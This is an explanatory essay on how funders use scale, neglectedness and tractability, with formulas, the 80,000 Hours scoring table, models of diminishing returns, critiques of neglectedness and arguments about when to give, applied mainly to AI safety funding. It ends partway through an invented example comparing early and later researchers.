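# Scale, neglectedness and tractability as a guide to funding AI safety

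## What do scale, neglectedness and tractability mean?

Scale, neglectedness and tractability are three quantities that some philanthropic funders estimate when they choose which problems to work on. Scale is the good that would come from solving the whole problem. Neglectedness is how few resources the problem already gets. Tractability is the share of the problem that a given percentage increase in resources would solve. Their product is an estimate of the good that one more dollar would do, so a funder can use it to compare problems as different as malaria, factory farming and nuclear war. The method has played a large part in bringing philanthropic money to AI safety, which is work on preventing catastrophic harm from advanced artificial intelligence.

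That money pays for quite different things. The field's largest philanthropic funder is Coefficient Giving, which was called Open Philanthropy until November 2025 and gets most of its money from the foundation Good Ventures. According to *Coefficient Giving Navigating Transformative AI Fund*, from the funding directory ResearchConnect, Coefficient Giving's AI fund supports technical research on making AI systems trustworthy and controllable, work on governance and policy, and "capacity building". Capacity building, also called field-building, means courses, fellowships, grants and new organisations that increase the number or skill of people working on the problem. EA Funds' *Transformative AI Fund* makes smaller grants, typically $10,000 to $150,000, to individuals and young organisations starting a project.

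In *Refining the Goals of GiveWell Labs*, Holden Karnofsky (2013) explained why he no longer thought a funder should simply pick the best applications as they arrive. Karnofsky had co-founded the charity evaluator GiveWell, and GiveWell Labs was the part of it that later became Open Philanthropy. His team had found it very hard to judge a project without knowing the cause it belonged to. A cause, in his sense, is roughly a set of problems whose people and organisations deal with one another and which take overlapping knowledge to evaluate. Even with the Cochrane Collaboration, whose work the team already knew well, it had to survey who else funded that kind of work before it could form a basic view. In unfamiliar areas, its opinions changed sharply with each new piece of information. Karnofsky also thought that some causes have few projects ready for funding until a funder commits to them,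 so a lack of applications is weak evidence that money has no use there.

Another reason is that causes may differ enormously in how much good a dollar does. Coefficient Giving's *Strategic Cause Selection* (2025) describes the choice of causes as the most important decision a philanthropist makes. That may be right, but the choice of grants within a cause matters too. In his talk *Prospecting for Gold* (2016), Owen Cotton-Barratt showed estimates for health programmes in poor countries, a single cause, in which the best were about 10,000 times as cost-effective as the worst. He treated the value of a grant as the product of the area, the intervention and the team, so a bad enough team can make a grant to a good cause nearly worthless.

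### From a checklist to a formula

The framework began as a list of criteria, with no arithmetic. In *GiveWell Labs*, Karnofsky (2011) set out what he wanted from individual projects, including that they would not happen without his funding. This criterion concerns the counterfactual, meaning what would have happened without the grant or programme. If another donor would otherwise have paid for the whole project, the grant's real effect is whatever that donor does with the money instead.

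A year later, Karnofsky (2012) extended the idea from projects to causes in *GiveWell Labs Update and Priority Causes*. He proposed listing all the causes one might work on and choosing among them by their potential impact and by how much other philanthropists underinvested in them. He knew of no established philanthropist who did this explicitly. Of 82 foundations his team examined, two worked on nuclear non-proliferation, one on biological threats, and none on any other global catastrophic risk apart from climate change.

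By 2014 the list had its familiar form. Karnofsky's *Narrowing down U.S. Policy Areas* named importance, tractability and crowdedness, though he said he could judge them only roughly. He thought he could sort issues into enormous, reasonable and minor importance, but had limited confidence even in that. He also found that the factors overlapped, because estimating how much good a victory would do requires some idea of which victories are possible. So he looked for causes that clearly stood out on one factor and did relatively well on the other two, rather than multiplying the factors together. In 2011 he had already rejected ranking projects by a single estimate of expected good.

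80,000 Hours, an organisation that advises people on how to do good with their careers, took the three names from GiveWell Labs. In *A framework for strategically selecting a cause*, Ben Todd (2013) asked whether a cause was important, tractable and uncrowded. He counted a cause as tractable if it had definite interventions with strong evidence behind them. This early definition is sensible, but it can't be used in a calculation.

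Cotton-Barratt, then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, supplied the calculation in December 2014. His *Estimating cost-effectiveness for problems of unknown difficulty* concerns research problems that somebody will probably solve sooner or later. For such a problem the counterfactual to funding is usually a later solution, and what the funder buys is time. Suppose a lone funder can spend a dollar on research now, or keep it for a year and spend it then. By the end of next year the total research is the same either way. Spending now brings some extra chance of having the answer a year early, and waiting brings a year's interest. Cotton-Barratt took the extra chance to be k/z, where z is everything spent on the problem so far and k is a constant that depends on how hard the problem seems. If having the answer a year early is worth B, then

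value of one more dollar spent now = k × B × (1/z)

Here B corresponds to scale, 1/z to neglectedness and k to tractability. Cotton-Barratt had not set out to reproduce the three-factor model, and he took the match as some evidence that the model is robust. But he assumed the 1/z term, which describes how the chance bought by an extra dollar falls as spending accumulates, rather than deriving it, so the agreement on neglectedness adds little evidence.

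For a field with other funders, he derived a similar formula, with annual spending in place of z. The tractability term becomes p/ln(y/z), where p is the chance of success by the time total spending reaches y. For nuclear fusion, he guessed $5 billion for annual spending, $1,000 billion for the annual benefit, and a 50% chance of success by the time spending reaches 100 times today's total. The natural logarithm of 100 is about 4.6, so each dollar returns 0.5 × 1,000 ÷ (5 × 4.6), or about $22. The guess about difficulty is the least certain, but because it enters through a logarithm, replacing 100 with 10,000 would only halve the answer. The estimate is much lower for a problem that may be impossible, because p itself is then tiny.

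### Three ratios and their product

Cotton-Barratt's 2016 talk dropped the story about research and gave a version that fits any kind of problem. Thomas Kwa (2022), in *Most problems fall within a 100x tractability range*, writes it out as three ratios:

- scale = good done ÷ % of the problem solved
- tractability = % of the problem solved ÷ % increase in resources
- neglectedness = % increase in resources ÷ extra dollar

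In the product, "% of the problem solved" cancels, and so does "% increase in resources". What remains is good done per extra dollar. With V for the good done, S for the share of the problem solved and R for the resources already at work, the same thing in calculus is

dV/dR = (dV/dS) × (dS ÷ (dR/R)) × (1/R)

Cotton-Barratt rightly called this factorisation mathematically trivial. It holds for any problem, so it gives no reason to favour one over another. All the information comes from the numbers people put into it. The reason to split the question up is that three smaller quantities may be easier to estimate than one large one.

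The product of scale, neglectedness and tractability is a marginal value, meaning the good done by the next dollar or the next person, not the average so far. Cotton-Barratt illustrates this with two gold seams, one small and easy to dig, the other large and harder. The first miner should go to the small seam and the next ten to the large one. Which seam has priority depends on whether one is placing a single miner or all eleven. Similarly, a problem can deserve far more of the world's money than AI safety does and still be a worse use of the next dollar.

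### The 80,000 Hours scoring table

The EA Forum's *ITN framework* dates the 80,000 Hours version to April 2016 and an update to October 2019. *Changes to how 80,000 Hours prioritises the world's problems* (2017) announced a revision that replaced the qualitative score for tractability with the percentage of the problem that doubling resources would solve. 80,000 Hours calls this "solvability".

Problems differ so much that ordinary numbers are awkward to use. 80,000 Hours' *A framework for comparing global problems in terms of expected impact* puts annual spending on global health at about $300 billion and spending against factory farming at under $100 million. It therefore scores each factor on a logarithmic scale, on which two extra points mean a factor of ten. The logarithm of a product is the sum of the logarithms, so the user adds the three scores instead of multiplying the factors.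 The table below gives the main columns. A QALY, or quality-adjusted life year, is one year of life in full health.

| Score | Scale: cut in extinction risk from solving the problem | Scale: QALYs saved each year | Neglectedness: direct annual spending | Neglectedness: full-time staff | Tractability: share solved by a doubling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 10% | | | | |
| 14 | 1% | 1 billion | | | |
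| 12 | 0.1% | 100 million | $100,000 or less | 1 or fewer | |
| 10 | 0.01% | 10 million | $1 million | 10 | |
| 8 | 0.001% | 1 million | $10 million | 100 | 100% |
| 6 | 0.0001% | 100,000 | $100 million | 1,000 | 10% |
| 4 | 0.00001% | 10,000 | $1 billion | 10,000 | 1% |
| 2 | 0.000001% | 1,000 | $10 billion | 100,000 | 0.1% |
| 0 | 0.0000001% | 100 | $100 billion | 1 million | 0.01% |

The two scale columns reflect a moral and empirical judgement that cutting extinction risk by 0.1% is worth about as much as saving 100 million QALYs a year. 80,000 Hours describes such exchange rates as extremely uncertain. They matter a good deal for AI safety because its scale score depends mostly on the extinction column. The scorer uses expected values for tractability, so a 10% chance of solving the whole problem counts the same as a certain 10% reduction in it.

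The neglectedness score covers only direct effort, which is work by people who are consciously trying to solve the problem. It leaves out indirect effort, which helps without having that aim. For example, most progress against ageing probably comes from general biomedical research, not from the few institutes devoted to ageing. An AI company that makes its product more reliable in order to sell it may also reduce some danger. Leaving out indirect effort makes a problem look more neglected than it is, and the scorer has to remember to correct for this. 80,000 Hours does so under tractability, because doubling the direct effort will solve less where others have already tried many of the promising approaches.

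The scorer also has to define the problem the same way for all three factors. Malaria will look more pressing than global health as a whole simply because it is an especially promising part of global health, and somebody with a favourite cause can improve its score by choosing how broadly to define it. Combining the scale of a broad problem with the budget of a narrow one is worse, because the resulting score applies to neither problem.

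### A worked problem

An invented problem might score 12 for scale, 8 for neglectedness and 4 for tractability, a total of 24. Solving it would save 100 million QALYs a year, and the table gives curing cancer the same scale score. About $10 million a year, or 100 full-time workers, goes into the problem, and doubling that effort would solve 1% of it.

By the ratios, solving 1% of the problem saves 1 million QALYs a year. Each 1% increase in resources solves 0.01% of the problem, and an extra dollar is a 0.00001% increase on $10 million. The product is 0.1 QALYs a year per dollar. One worker corresponds to $100,000 here, so an extra worker saves 10,000 QALYs a year. On the extinction column, the same steps give a reduction in risk of 0.00001% per worker. These are exactly the figures that 80,000 Hours attaches to a sum of 24. (The sum spreads the gain evenly over the 100 new workers; with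 diminishing returns, where each further dollar achieves less than the one before it, the first of them would do somewhat more than the last.)

If the same problem received $1 billion a year and nothing else changed, its neglectedness score would fall to 4 and the sum to 20. The extra worker would then save 100 QALYs a year, or about two lives.

80,000 Hours warns that these conversions are "extremely approximate" and advises using the scores only to compare problems with each other. Even then, it treats a gap of three points or fewer as a close call and is reasonably confident only when the gap is at least four points, a factor of 100 on this scale. Its scores sometimes implied that one problem was 10,000 times better to work on than another, which it did not believe. It has since stopped publishing numerical scores with its list of problems. Its website director, replying to *Should 80,000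 Hours be more transparent about how they rank*, explained that the numbers seemed more precise than they were and that the organisation's views had not really been based on them, although its views are still substantially based on the three factors. 80,000 Hours has ranked risks from AI as its top problem since 2016.

Coefficient Giving also still uses the three criteria, but over the past decade it has put significantly more weight on importance and somewhat less on tractability. The formula gives no reason to weight the factors differently, since a tenfold difference in any of them changes the product tenfold. Unequal weights do make sense for a funder that trusts some of its estimates more than others, and Coefficient Giving says that tractability is hard to assess over the medium term because causes that look hopeless in the second year can become tractable by the fifth.

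## Why would a dollar do more in a neglected field?

A dollar does more in a neglected field if funders and researchers take the best opportunities first, leaving worse ones for whoever comes later. Without this further assumption, the three-factor formula cannot show that money does more where there is less of it. 80,000 Hours gives the example of mass childhood immunisation, an extremely effective way to improve global health. Governments and several large foundations already pay for it, so a new donor will probably have to fund something less effective.

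How much less good depends on how quickly the opportunities get worse, and this varies a lot between plausible cases.

### How steeply returns fall

Let R be the resources already at work on a problem and U(R) the total good they do. The marginal value is the slope of U. If returns are logarithmic, then

U(R) = k × ln(R), and dU/dR = k/R

Every doubling of R adds the same amount of good, about 0.69k. Going from $1 billion to $2 billion does as much good as going from $1 million to $2 million, but it costs a thousand times as much, so each dollar does a thousandth of the good. Similarly, a dollar does a hundred times as much good in a field with a hundredth of another field's resources, if k is the same in both. This is a big assumption, because k includes both the scale of the problem and its tractability.

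With a square-root curve, U(R) = k√R and the slope is k/(2√R). Returns still diminish, but a dollar does only ten times as much good in the smaller field. The three-factor formula can represent this correctly, because doubling resources does ten times as much good in the larger field, which offsets part of its hundredfold disadvantage in neglectedness. A scorer who gave both fields the same tractability would overstate the smaller field's advantage by a factor of ten.

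Both curves are isoelastic, meaning that marginal value is proportional to 1/R^η. Returns are logarithmic when η is 1 and follow a square root when η is ½. According to the EA Forum post *Pareto distributed opportunities imply isoelastic utility*, Open Philanthropy modelled GiveWell's returns in 2021 with η = 0.375, and later described logarithmic returns as its default assumption about grantmaking. The post suggests that the default may be mostly for convenience. The choice matters because a hundredfold difference in funding makes a hundredfold difference in marginal value under logarithmic returns, but less than a sixfold difference at η = 0.375.

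An S-shaped curve rises slowly, then steeply, then levels off. If a project needs staff, equipment and know-how before it produces anything, its first dollars do little. In an invented example, the good done is k × R²/(R² + 100), where R is funding in millions of dollars, so $10 million solves half of the problem. The next dollar does 25 times as much good in a field that already has $10 million as in one that has $100,000. The table compares two fields with these budgets and the same curve.

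| Returns | Total good | Good done by the next dollar | Smaller field's value per dollar, relative to the larger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | kR | k | 1 |
| Isoelastic, η = 0.375 | kR^0.625 | 0.625k/R^0.375 | 5.6 |
| Square root | k√R | k/(2√R) | 10 |
| Logarithmic | k ln(R) | k/R | 100 |
| S-shaped (invented example) | kR²/(R² + 100) | 200kR/(R² + 100)² | 0.04 |

### Problems of unknown difficulty

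The main theoretical argument for the logarithmic curve is about research. *Estimating the cost-effectiveness of research* (Cotton-Barratt, 2014) introduces a series of posts that focus on research. Cotton-Barratt thought much of the method would also suit other one-off projects of unknown difficulty, perhaps including political lobbying.

Cotton-Barratt supposes that a problem has a difficulty D, where spending less than D achieves nothing and spending D solves the whole problem. Returns would not diminish smoothly if everyone knew D, but nobody does, so the chance of success rises gradually with spending. He is interested in problems whose difficulty people cannot estimate even to within a factor of ten. His rough test is that, for any X, they would put at most a 30% chance on D lying between X and 10X.

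He approximates such beliefs by spreading the probability evenly over orders of magnitude, from x, the smallest sum that could plausibly be enough, to y, the largest. Then

chance of success by the time spending reaches z = ln(z/x) ÷ ln(y/x)

Suppose that x is $1 million and y is $10 billion. There are four factors of ten between them, each with a 25% chance of success, so each doubling has a chance of about 7.5%. The slope of the formula is 1/(z × ln(y/x)), which is proportional to 1/z, as with logarithmic returns. If the field then spends $10 million without success, the lowest factor of ten is ruled out and the other three share its probability. The slope becomes 1/(z × ln(y/z)), and the next doubling has a 10% chance of success.

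Failure raises the chance of success on the next doubling because people in the model learn only that the problem was not among the easiest they had imagined. Real researchers learn more than this. As Cotton-Barratt points out, they can see that another $100 today will not produce fusion power today. He also tried the Pareto distribution, which follows from having no idea of the scale of the difficulty. It gives a chance of α/z per extra dollar, where α is a constant. The agreement is only mildly reassuring, since both distributions start from the same kind of ignorance.

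The assumption of ignorance is the one most likely to fail. If a project includes a predictable chore that takes 1,000 units of resources, it can't succeed with less, and the chance of success may rise quickly just above that level. If a slow but certain method takes 100,000 units, the chance of success jumps at that point. The model also treats all resources as interchangeable, though Cotton-Barratt doubts that this matters much. *Solving Problems of Unknown Difficulty* (Wu, 2026) uses a richer model, in which someone thinks up approaches of unknown quality and divides a fixed budget of effort among them. The problem's difficulty, also unknown, determines how fast the good approaches succeed. A run of failures may therefore mean that the problem is hard or only that people have been trying the wrong approaches.

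Cotton-Barratt has a second argument for fields that contain many problems, as most do. He assumes that the problems' difficulties are spread fairly evenly over several orders of magnitude, that harder problems aren't systematically more valuable, and that no single discovery is worth far more than the rest. Say there are 20 problems that cost about $1 million each and 20 that cost about $10 million each. Researchers who start with the easiest spend $20 million on the first batch and $200 million on the second, for about the same benefit. So the field's actual benefit, as well as its expected benefit, will grow roughly with the logarithm of spending. The same holds if researchers choose problems by their ratio of benefit to cost.

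If researchers work on all of a field's problems at once, returns can fall more slowly than under the logarithmic rule, where doubling the effort halves the marginal value. In one of Cotton-Barratt's examples, a field has 100 equally valuable problems, each 5% harder than the one before. Going from 1,000 to 2,000 units of effort cuts the marginal value by a factor of about 1.4. With 200 problems, the factor is 1.9.

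Some evidence of diminishing returns comes from real fields. Cotton-Barratt cites the philosopher Nicholas Rescher, who observed in 1978 that first-rate scientific discoveries arrived at a steady rate while the resources going into science grew exponentially, as logarithmic returns would predict. New drug approvals in the United States show the same pattern, although it's unclear how much of that comes from using up the easy discoveries. Roland Wagner-Döbler compared the number of first-rate contributors to a field with its total number of contributors, and found a logarithmic relationship in mature fields and a square-root relationship in new ones.

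Wagner-Döbler's result matters here because neglected fields are often new. If two new fields follow the same curve and one has a hundredth of the other's resources, his result implies that a dollar would do ten times as much in the smaller field, rather than the hundred times that the logarithmic rule gives. This isn't a firm correction, because his count of contributors is only a proxy for progress. But Cotton-Barratt also expects the logarithmic rule to break down near the beginning and end of a field, so the hundredfold figure is best treated as an estimate for a funder who knows little else about the fields.

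### Can low tractability cancel the advantage?

A neglected problem may have a much smaller k than a crowded one. In *Most problems fall within a 100x tractability range*, Kwa argues that the difference is usually limited. His baseline is a problem that has a 10% chance of being solved by a doubling of resources. If a problem were ten times less tractable, each doubling would add only one percentage point, and reaching 10% would take ten doublings, or about a thousand times today's resources. Kwa thinks that with that much, humanity would have a far better than 10% chance of founding a Mars colony or proving the Riemann hypothesis, a famous unproved conjecture in mathematics. One doubling would solve a problem ten times more tractable than the baseline, and such problems are rare.

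That puts most problems within a factor of ten of the baseline on either side. Neglectedness varies much more, by a factor of a million in the 80,000 Hours table. So if Kwa is right, a large enough difference in funding will usually outweigh any difference in tractability. A hundredfold difference in funding might not, because two problems at opposite ends of his range also differ a hundredfold in tractability.

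In the comments on the post, a reader asked whether Kwa was assuming his conclusion. He answered that he assumed tractability changes little as a problem gets more resources, and inferred from this that it varies little between problems. But this is the assumption of logarithmic returns again, and a problem's returns can be far from logarithmic at its current level of funding. Another reader gave the example of the Covid vaccine. When the disease appeared, going from $1 million to $2 million could not have given an appreciable chance of making a vaccine and distributing it to billions of people, whereas going from $100 billion to $200 billion would have. The next doubling, which is the one a funder pays for, may therefore achieve little even if the average over many doublings is respectable.

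Kwa's lower limit is also less convincing for the most neglected problems. A thousand times the present resources would be $100 billion a year for a problem that now gets $100 million, which sounds like an overwhelming effort. For a problem that gets $100,000, it would be only $100 million, which may not be much if the problem is hard.

Readers also disagreed about a school student who has spent 100 hours on a mathematics problem and failed. One thought the chance of solving it in the next 100 hours was probably above 1%, because the student might find a trick. Another thought less than 1% was reasonable for a student who had used every tool they knew and couldn't learn new ones. The chance seems to depend mainly on whether the student can learn new tools. Researchers can usually acquire new tools, which favours Kwa's view, but they may not find the right ones.

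Kwa excludes problems that may be impossible in theory and problems for which nobody has a plan of attack. The mathematician Richard Hamming said Bell Labs did not work on time travel, teleportation or antigravity because nobody had a plan of attack. Cotton-Barratt makes a similar exception for problems that are necessarily hard and far from solution, such as sending people to other stars. One of Kwa's readers noted that Rob Bensinger had described the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, one of the oldest AI safety organisations, as seeing no promising angle of attack on the core of AI risk. If that view is correct, AI safety may be one of the problems Kwa excludes.

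The range also depends on the assumption that effort helps. Another reader reported Luke Muehlhauser as saying that almost all the AI governance interventions he looks into are as likely to do harm as good. Extra money for such interventions might have an expected value near or below zero, however neglected the field is.

### The case against neglectedness

*Against neglectedness*, an essay on the effective altruism movement's discussion site, the EA Forum, argues that 80,000 Hours gives neglectedness far too much weight. Two of its objections are about algebra. If nobody works on a problem, the percentage increase in resources is undefined because calculating it requires dividing by zero. A larger gift can also count as a smaller percentage increase. Adding $100 to $100,000 is an increase of 0.1%, while adding $200 to $1 million is an increase of 0.02%.

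Neither complaint weakens the framework much. One reader replied that it is meant for additions that are small relative to what is already there, and that for an empty field one can use absolute amounts instead. In the example of the two gifts, the smaller percentage is only one of the factors multiplied together, so the $200 will still do more good if a 1% increase is valuable enough in the larger field.

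A better objection is that diminishing returns are an empirical claim that people often fail to check for each field. The essay criticizes 80,000 Hours' profile of climate change for listing the roughly $8 billion a year that the US government was spending on it as an argument against working on it. A bigger problem has more sub-problems at every level of difficulty, so it takes more money to use up the easy ones. In the logarithmic formula, too, k/R stays the same if k and R are both a hundred times larger. The $8 billion figure on its own is therefore not an argument against working on climate change.

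The essay lists several reasons why returns might fall slowly or even rise. Early work may show where the good opportunities are, new technology may create others, and people may choose so badly that the best ones stay open. By the essay's count, four of the 76 British animal charities listed on Wikipedia seemed to focus on factory farming, which it calls by far the most important near-term issue in that area. A reader replied that even random choices use up some of the best opportunities, so anyone who can pick the best of what remains still meets diminishing returns. That is true, but with four charities in 76 the effect would be small. The example shows that animal welfare was too broad a category for judging neglectedness. Factory farming was a neglected problem within a fairly crowded field, and a funder who looked only at the total for animal charities would have missed it.

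Another defence of neglectedness is that in a crowded field, somebody else would probably have had the same idea anyway. The essay's author answered that this depends on how much of the available work people are already doing, and that a very large field may have a larger share of its work undone than a small one. The answer is sound but hard to use, because a field's budget is much easier to find out than how much of its work is undone.

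The essay also argues that a few unusual people solve most problems, so a person's fit with a cause can matter more than how crowded the cause is. An 80,000 Hours staff member replied that the organization's framework already scores personal fit, which can make a difference of up to a hundredfold. This part of the dispute is more about careers than donations.

In the discussion, the author argued that neglectedness is such a weak guide that people should abandon it. He first accepted that it roughly tracks value when everything else is equal, but later withdrew that too. He reasoned that if people are rational enough to choose the best problems within a cause, they should also tend to choose the best causes, so having many people in a field would be a sign that it is worth entering. A reader replied that people think very differently about these two choices and are more rational about one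 than the other. In a later exchange, an 80,000 Hours staff member thought that such complications probably narrow the gap between AI safety and climate change without reversing their order. The organisation's considered view was already that the gap is smaller than the formula implied.

One objection in the essay is that some problems yield almost no benefit until they are completely solved. The essay suggests "friendly AI" as an example, since a design with any flaw might still be catastrophic. If such a problem needs a fixed amount of work, every hour contributes equally and there are no diminishing returns.

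This is correct when the amount of work is known. But Cotton-Barratt's single problem also yields nothing until it is solved, and his diminishing returns come entirely from not knowing how much work that will take. It follows, as finm (2024) points out in *Beware point estimates of problem difficulty*, that the less certain people are about a problem's difficulty, the less likely a marginal contribution is to decide whether they solve it in time.

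Suppose that others will have spent $90 million by the time a solution is needed, and that a funder can add $20 million. If the solution costs exactly $100 million, the gift is certain to be decisive. If the cost is equally likely to fall in any order of magnitude between $1 million and $10 billion, the chance is about 2%. Now suppose the same $20 million goes to a field where others would have spent only $1 million. If the solution costs exactly $100 million, the gift achieves nothing, but with the wide range of possible costs it has a 33% chance of being decisive. The neglected field is therefore the better choice when the difficulty is very uncertain, though a confident estimate can favour the field that is nearly finished.

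### Fields too small to use the money

A very neglected field may have nothing to fund. *A cause can be too neglected* compares an obscure cause, such as insect suffering, with a familiar service, such as a suicide hotline. Many people know how to run a hotline and can teach others, existing organisations can take a donor's money, and new ones can explain to other donors what they do. Someone starting work on insect suffering has to build most of this first. Similarly, a commenter on Kwa's post had proposed adaptation to extreme heat as a cause for donors, but concluded that it could not be one after finding no organisation that worked on it.

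These cases resemble the lower part of an S-shaped curve. 80,000 Hours accepts that returns may increase at very small scales, but it isn't sure, because early work also shows whether a problem is worth pursuing. It thinks increasing returns are more likely within a single organisation than across a whole problem. It is also reluctant to give the highest neglectedness scores. Unless a thorough search shows otherwise, it assumes that a problem receives at least $1 million, because some group it hasn't heard of is probably working on it. This assumption guards against exaggerating neglect, but it doesn't help a funder who has found a truly empty field.

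What a funder can achieve there depends on how much it can commit. In the invented S-shaped example, giving $100,000 to an empty field solves 0.01% of the problem, or 0.1% per million dollars. Giving $10 million solves half of it, or 5% per million. The average dollar does 50 times as much in the larger commitment, although the first $100,000 achieves equally little in both. A small donor who can't coordinate with others would be right to stay away. A large funder should evaluate the whole sum it might spend, because the value of the first dollar would lead it to underestimate the rest.

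### Neglect for good and bad reasons

Even if returns diminish smoothly in every field, a dollar may not do more in a neglected one. Suppose that all donors were well informed, cared about the same outcomes and moved their money to wherever the next dollar would do the most good. They would keep moving it until the next dollar did equal good in every field they funded, so a newcomer would gain nothing by choosing the smallest. Small fields would be small because they had few good opportunities, and some fields would get no money because even the first dollar would do less good there than elsewhere.

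Research on ageing may be a partial example. 80,000 Hours attributes almost two thirds of the world's ill health to ageing in some way, yet only a tiny number of institutes try to prevent its underlying causes. One reason is that many scientists believe the problem is very hard. They could be wrong, or the benefit could be large enough to outweigh the difficulty, but a funder who treats the small number of institutes as a reason to give also has to consider why scientists stay away.

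80,000 Hours accepts that neglect is a good sign only when others neglect a problem for bad reasons, but argues that such reasons are common because society is far from efficient at doing good. A particularly important one is that other people don't value the outcome. If society funds every field until the next dollar does one unit of good by society's own standards, a donor who cares five times as much about what one field achieves gets five units from the next dollar there. This advantage doesn't depend on the shape of the curve or the size of the budget. 80,000 Hours thinks that society greatly undervalues the interests of future generations, and expects unusually large returns from work on their behalf.

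Oesterheld (2020) distinguishes three meanings of neglectedness: that extra resources would go to promising interventions, that a donor cares much more about the cause than society does, and the amount that society currently spends on it. The first is already close to an estimate of marginal value. The other two are easier to measure, but they matter only as proxies for what extra resources would do. The amount spent is the weaker proxy, since it could equally be low because nobody has noticed the problem or because many people have examined it and given up.

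For AI safety, a difference in values can only partly explain the neglect. A catastrophe that ended humanity would kill everyone now alive, and most donors care about them. If few donors paid to prevent it, many must have thought the danger wasn't real, thought nothing useful could be done yet, or never considered the problem. The neglect is an opportunity if donors had never considered the problem, but if they had studied it and found nothing worth funding, it is evidence of low tractability, and a funder would need some reason to think them mistaken. 80,000 Hours suggests asking whether markets, governments or other altruists could be expected to deal with the problem, and whether the research is new or falls between two disciplines, since academics are most likely to overlook such work.

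## When is early money worth more than later money?

Early money is worth more than later money when its effects grow faster than the money would have grown as an investment, or when the later money would come too late to use. A funder deciding when to give has to compare the same field at two dates, so comparing how neglected different fields are today can't settle the question.

With logarithmic returns, a dollar spent today does k/R of good. A dollar invested for t years at an interest rate r becomes (1 + r)^t dollars, and each of those does k′/R′, where k′ and R′ are the later values. So

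value of waiting ÷ value of spending now = (1 + r)^t × (k′/k) × (R/R′)

A hypothetical field gets $10 million a year now and will get $100 million a year in five years. At 7% interest, each dollar held back grows to $1.40 by then. If tractability, k, stays the same, waiting does only 0.14 times as much good as spending now. But if people learn enough in those five years to make the problem ten times more tractable, waiting does 1.4 times as much good, even though the field is equally neglected today in both cases.

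### Ord on early and late work

In an essay from the mid-2010s, Toby Ord, a philosopher then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, compared the reasons for working on existential risks early with the reasons for working on them later. Existential risks are threats of human extinction or some similarly permanent loss. His reasoning also applies to money that pays for such work.

His reason for delay is what he calls nearsightedness. The further away a threat is, the harder it is to see what form it will take and what would help. Someone who spends a decade making self-improving AI safer may later learn that AI was not the largest risk, that she worked on the wrong part of the problem, that policy mattered more, or that mainstream AI researchers would have done the work anyway. In any of these cases, she would have achieved more by waiting until she knew.

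Against this, Ord gives several reasons to start early. One is course setting, since a movement that is training specialists for the wrong risk wastes less effort if somebody notices sooner. Early grants can also set a course. *we need unhobbled donors*, a 2026 essay on the forum LessWrong, argues that large new funders will at first choose among existing organisations, so early donors influence which organisations those funders expand. This gives early money more influence, but it also means that later funding can compound an early mistake.

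Self-improvement is another reason early money can be worth more. A student who takes a degree at 20 can use it for longer than one who takes it at 50. Similarly, the earlier an organisation improves its management or becomes less likely to collapse, the longer it benefits. Ord includes only lasting improvements that need little upkeep.

Ord gives most weight to growth, in which early labour produces more labour later, for example when people who join a movement recruit and train others. He thinks an extra hour of movement building early on could very well produce a hundred extra hours later. Growth slows once the easiest people to reach have joined, and growing too fast can dilute a movement, change its values or make it more likely to fall apart.

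Ord is least certain about serial depth, the idea that some work has stages that people have to finish in order. Builders can't put up the tenth floor of a skyscraper before the ninth. If safety research is like this, a large sum in the last year can't replace smaller sums over the previous ten. Organisations also need time to hire and to earn the trust of policymakers. But Ord could not say how many years ahead the work has to begin, and the examples he knew from business suggested a couple of years at most.

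Ord concluded that people should do more course setting, self-improvement and growth over the following decade, and leave most research on specific risks until later. Research on specific risks could plausibly have less than a tenth of the expected value it would have if done later, while early work on growth or course setting could produce ten times as much value. These are guesses, and they depend on a distant deadline. In a survey of 174 experts he cites, the median date for a 50% chance of roughly human-level AI was 2040, and among leading AI researchers it was 2050. That left 25 to 35 years for recruits to bring in other recruits.

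Ord allowed some exceptions, because early research can show whether a risk is credible, make the subject respectable to academics, and give a movement something concrete to show its supporters. He later added Cotton-Barratt's argument that if the danger comes sooner than expected, few people will have worked on it by then, so each will have made more difference. Some early research is therefore worth doing as a hedge, even if an early danger seems unlikely.

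### The case for patience

Philip Trammell, an economist at Oxford's Global Priorities Institute, has argued that philanthropists should take much longer delays seriously, even centuries. He explains this position, called patient philanthropy, in an interview by Wiblin, Lempel and Harris (2020), *Phil Trammell on how becoming a ‘patient philanthropist’ might allow you to...* The US stock market has returned over 7% a year on average for the past century. At that rate, money roughly doubles every decade and grows about a thousandfold in a century. Most people also prefer to have things soon, so a patient donor can buy influence over the future cheaply. For example, Trammell says a hundred-year lease on land costs about 90% of the price of outright ownership, so the right to the land after the lease ends costs only about 10%.

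He also expects later donors to know more. Two hundred years ago nobody could have known that giving out bed nets would prevent malaria. And if the future is long, the best time to spend the money probably isn't today. The main risks of waiting are that somebody seizes the fund, that its trustees drift from its purpose, or that a catastrophe makes it useless.

Returns on capital matter much less over a few years. Two years at 7% add 14%, and a small change in what the money can achieve would outweigh that. For AI safety, better knowledge is the stronger reason to wait. Trammell made an exception for AI. He thought donors should spend a lot now if transformative AI, meaning AI powerful enough to change society profoundly, is likely within about a decade. If it is further off, he found the answer ambiguous, partly because AI could also raise the return on savings.

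Trammell offers a test for claims that early spending compounds. The benefits have to grow faster than the interest rate for as long as the money would otherwise have stayed invested. He doubts that gifts to poor households pass this test, because people invest only a little of any extra income. The test is easier for a growing research field to pass if transformative AI is near, because the field needs to grow faster than the stock market only until then, and a few years of fast growth may be enough.

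The value of early money also depends on what other funders do. *Dynamic public good provision under time preference heterogeneity* (Trammell 2024) models two funders who pay for the same public good but differ in how much they care about the future. In the simplest version, the impatient funder pays for everything up to some date and the patient one pays for everything after it. The patient funder saves at first because the early years already have more money than it would have chosen. A patient donor to AI safety might do the same while others are spending fast. But the model assumes that the good done each year depends only on that year's spending, so it leaves out one of the main reasons to spend early, which is that a researcher trained this year can be useful in the next.

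The EA Forum post *patient vs urgent longtermism* recommends spending over saving at current margins, both for people who want to influence the distant future and for people who worry about the next few decades, but it does not present either recommendation as robust. Evidence on how the cost of reducing existential risk changes over time would help, but *A Simple Case for Patient Philanthropy* says there is no simple model or empirical finding for this.

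### One researcher now or one in five years

In an invented example, a funder can add one researcher to a field now or in five years. Researchers bring in others through teaching, supervising and hiring, so each group grows by 20% a year. After five years, the early researcher has become a group of about 2.5 people (1.2^5), while the later one is just starting. If both groups grow at the same rate from then on, the early one stays about 2.5 times as large.

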